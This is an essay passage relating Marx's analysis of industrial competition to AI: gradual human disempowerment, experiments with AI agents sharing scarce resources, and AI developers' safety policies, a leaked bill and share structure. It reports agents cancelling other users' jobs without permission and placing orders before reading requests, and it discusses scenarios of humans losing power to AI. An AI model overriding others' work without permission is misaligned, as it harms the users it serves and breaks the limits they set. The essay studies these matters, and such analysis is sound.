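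Marx's chapter on the working day supports their argument only in part. The mills needed workers, but that gave no individual owner a reason to look after his own workers. It did give workers bargaining power, because they could withhold their labor, and they would lose that power if machines could replace them all.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the economic argument leaves out who owns the machines. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and aligned AI could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, firms could create more of these systems until the wages barely covered the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. The paper therefore predicts that wealth and power will concentrate in a few people's hands, and considers it about ten times less likely that all humans would lose power despite well-aligned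 AI. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have strong reason to stop competing before they destroyed themselves, and truthful AI could warn them in time.

This criticism makes class relevant again. A small group that owns the productive capital, facing a majority with nothing to sell, is much closer to what Marx described than humanity as a whole losing control. But the owners might not be safe either. Kulveit and his co-authors cite Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite a strong starting position.

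One of the paper's authors, in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is unsure whether even perfectly aligned AI representatives would solve collective action problems. He imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might use their intelligence to make more elaborate threats and commitments. He thinks the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

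Another objection continues the dispute between Thompson and Althusser. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main force in history. He says they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it, so in them society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and fight over it, perhaps before the most powerful AI arrives. He calls such an upheaval, set off by the expectation of advanced AI, a social singularity.

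The Factory Acts are a good example of the feedback Jedlička has in mind. His criticism is not entirely fair to Kulveit and his co-authors, though, because they explain why resistance might fail. Automated police could stop protests before they spread, and companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. If they are right, timing matters a great deal, because workers who organise while employers still need them have much more power than those who wait until they have been replaced.

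### What happens when every user has an agent

The AI company Anthropic expects some institutions to end up with no human participants, because AI agents will outcompete people on speed or cost (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). Experiments have begun to test how agents behave when each works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five leading models on 77 scenarios in which several users had to share a scarce resource. It compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Agents could message one another in only some of the teams.

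In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent working for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they could not. When four programmers needed changes merged before a deadline, the single agent achieved 92%, while separate agents that could exchange comments achieved 81%. At a fully booked clinic, agents had to find room for urgent patients by moving other people's appointments. The single agent succeeded in 84% of cases, and separate agents that could exchange messages succeeded in about 70%. In group food orders and travel bookings, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

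The separate agents failed in several ways. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything dropped from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so some of the agents' restraint hurt the group's results. In the group orders, the agent placing the order often did so before reading the message with the request.

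None of this is competition in Marx's sense, because no agent lost its place to a more efficient rival and no user went out of business. Many of the agents also did too little, whereas Marx's manufacturers ran their machines too long. The experiment supports Critch's more general premise that agents can each serve their own users and still produce a worse result for the group than a single agent would. The result also depends on the rules the agents work under. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent. For group orders, putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference. But when software blocked each order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 orders succeeded, compared with 46% when the agents just tried again.

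Like a Factory Act, that check binds every agent at once. But someone has to be able to impose it, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be no one who can in systems that arise on their own.

AI agents can also do badly as a group because they think alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other almost empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, whereas a mill-owner who shortened his hours alone would have lost money. The agents crowded together because they all made the same mistaken prediction. Copies of the same model are interchangeable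 in a way that Marx's capitalists never were, and this can produce a bad result that nobody chose even without competitive pressure.

### AI developers as a test case

The companies that build these systems say that their rivals limit what they can do about safety. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

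Such statements do not prove that the companies had no choice, any more than the mill-owners' warnings about shorter hours did. Testing the claim would require knowing how many customers and how much investment a developer would lose by pausing, and how quickly. A company well ahead of its rivals, like Marx's innovator, may have some profit to spare.

Anthropic's argument also differs from the mill-owners' because Anthropic claims that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, which would be a reason not to pause even if the company could easily afford it. The orphans Owen stopped employing benefited whatever other mills did, but a developer that pauses alone cannot protect anyone from a system that a rival builds. The argument is only as strong as the company's grounds for believing that it is more careful than its rivals, and each rival can believe the same about itself.

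A developer that really feels this pressure should want a law that binds its rivals too, as the Staffordshire potteries did. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would not require a licence for the people who evaluate AI systems, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

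Anthropic proposed a law, as one would expect of a firm that cannot solve the problem alone. But pressure from American rivals does not explain why it would prefer a weak law to a strong one, since either would bind them all. It may have feared foreign competitors, which Congress cannot bind, or thought a stricter bill would not pass. It may also have wanted to protect its profits, which a law can reduce even if it binds every firm. The bill alone does not show which of these reasons mattered most.

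Anthropic's planned share structure gives clearer evidence of choice. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the structure as set out in the company's October filing to go public. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company they own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

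Owen had to find partners who would tolerate his schools and shorter hours, whereas Anthropic's founders have set up the company so that public shareholders can hardly outvote them. If the founders put profit before safety, they cannot easily blame shareholders. But the company still has to compete with rivals and raise money for computing power, and investors who dislike its decisions can sell their shares, which makes new capital more expensive. The founders can therefore give up some profit for safety, but how much they can give up before the company falls behind depends on its lead and on what its rivals do.
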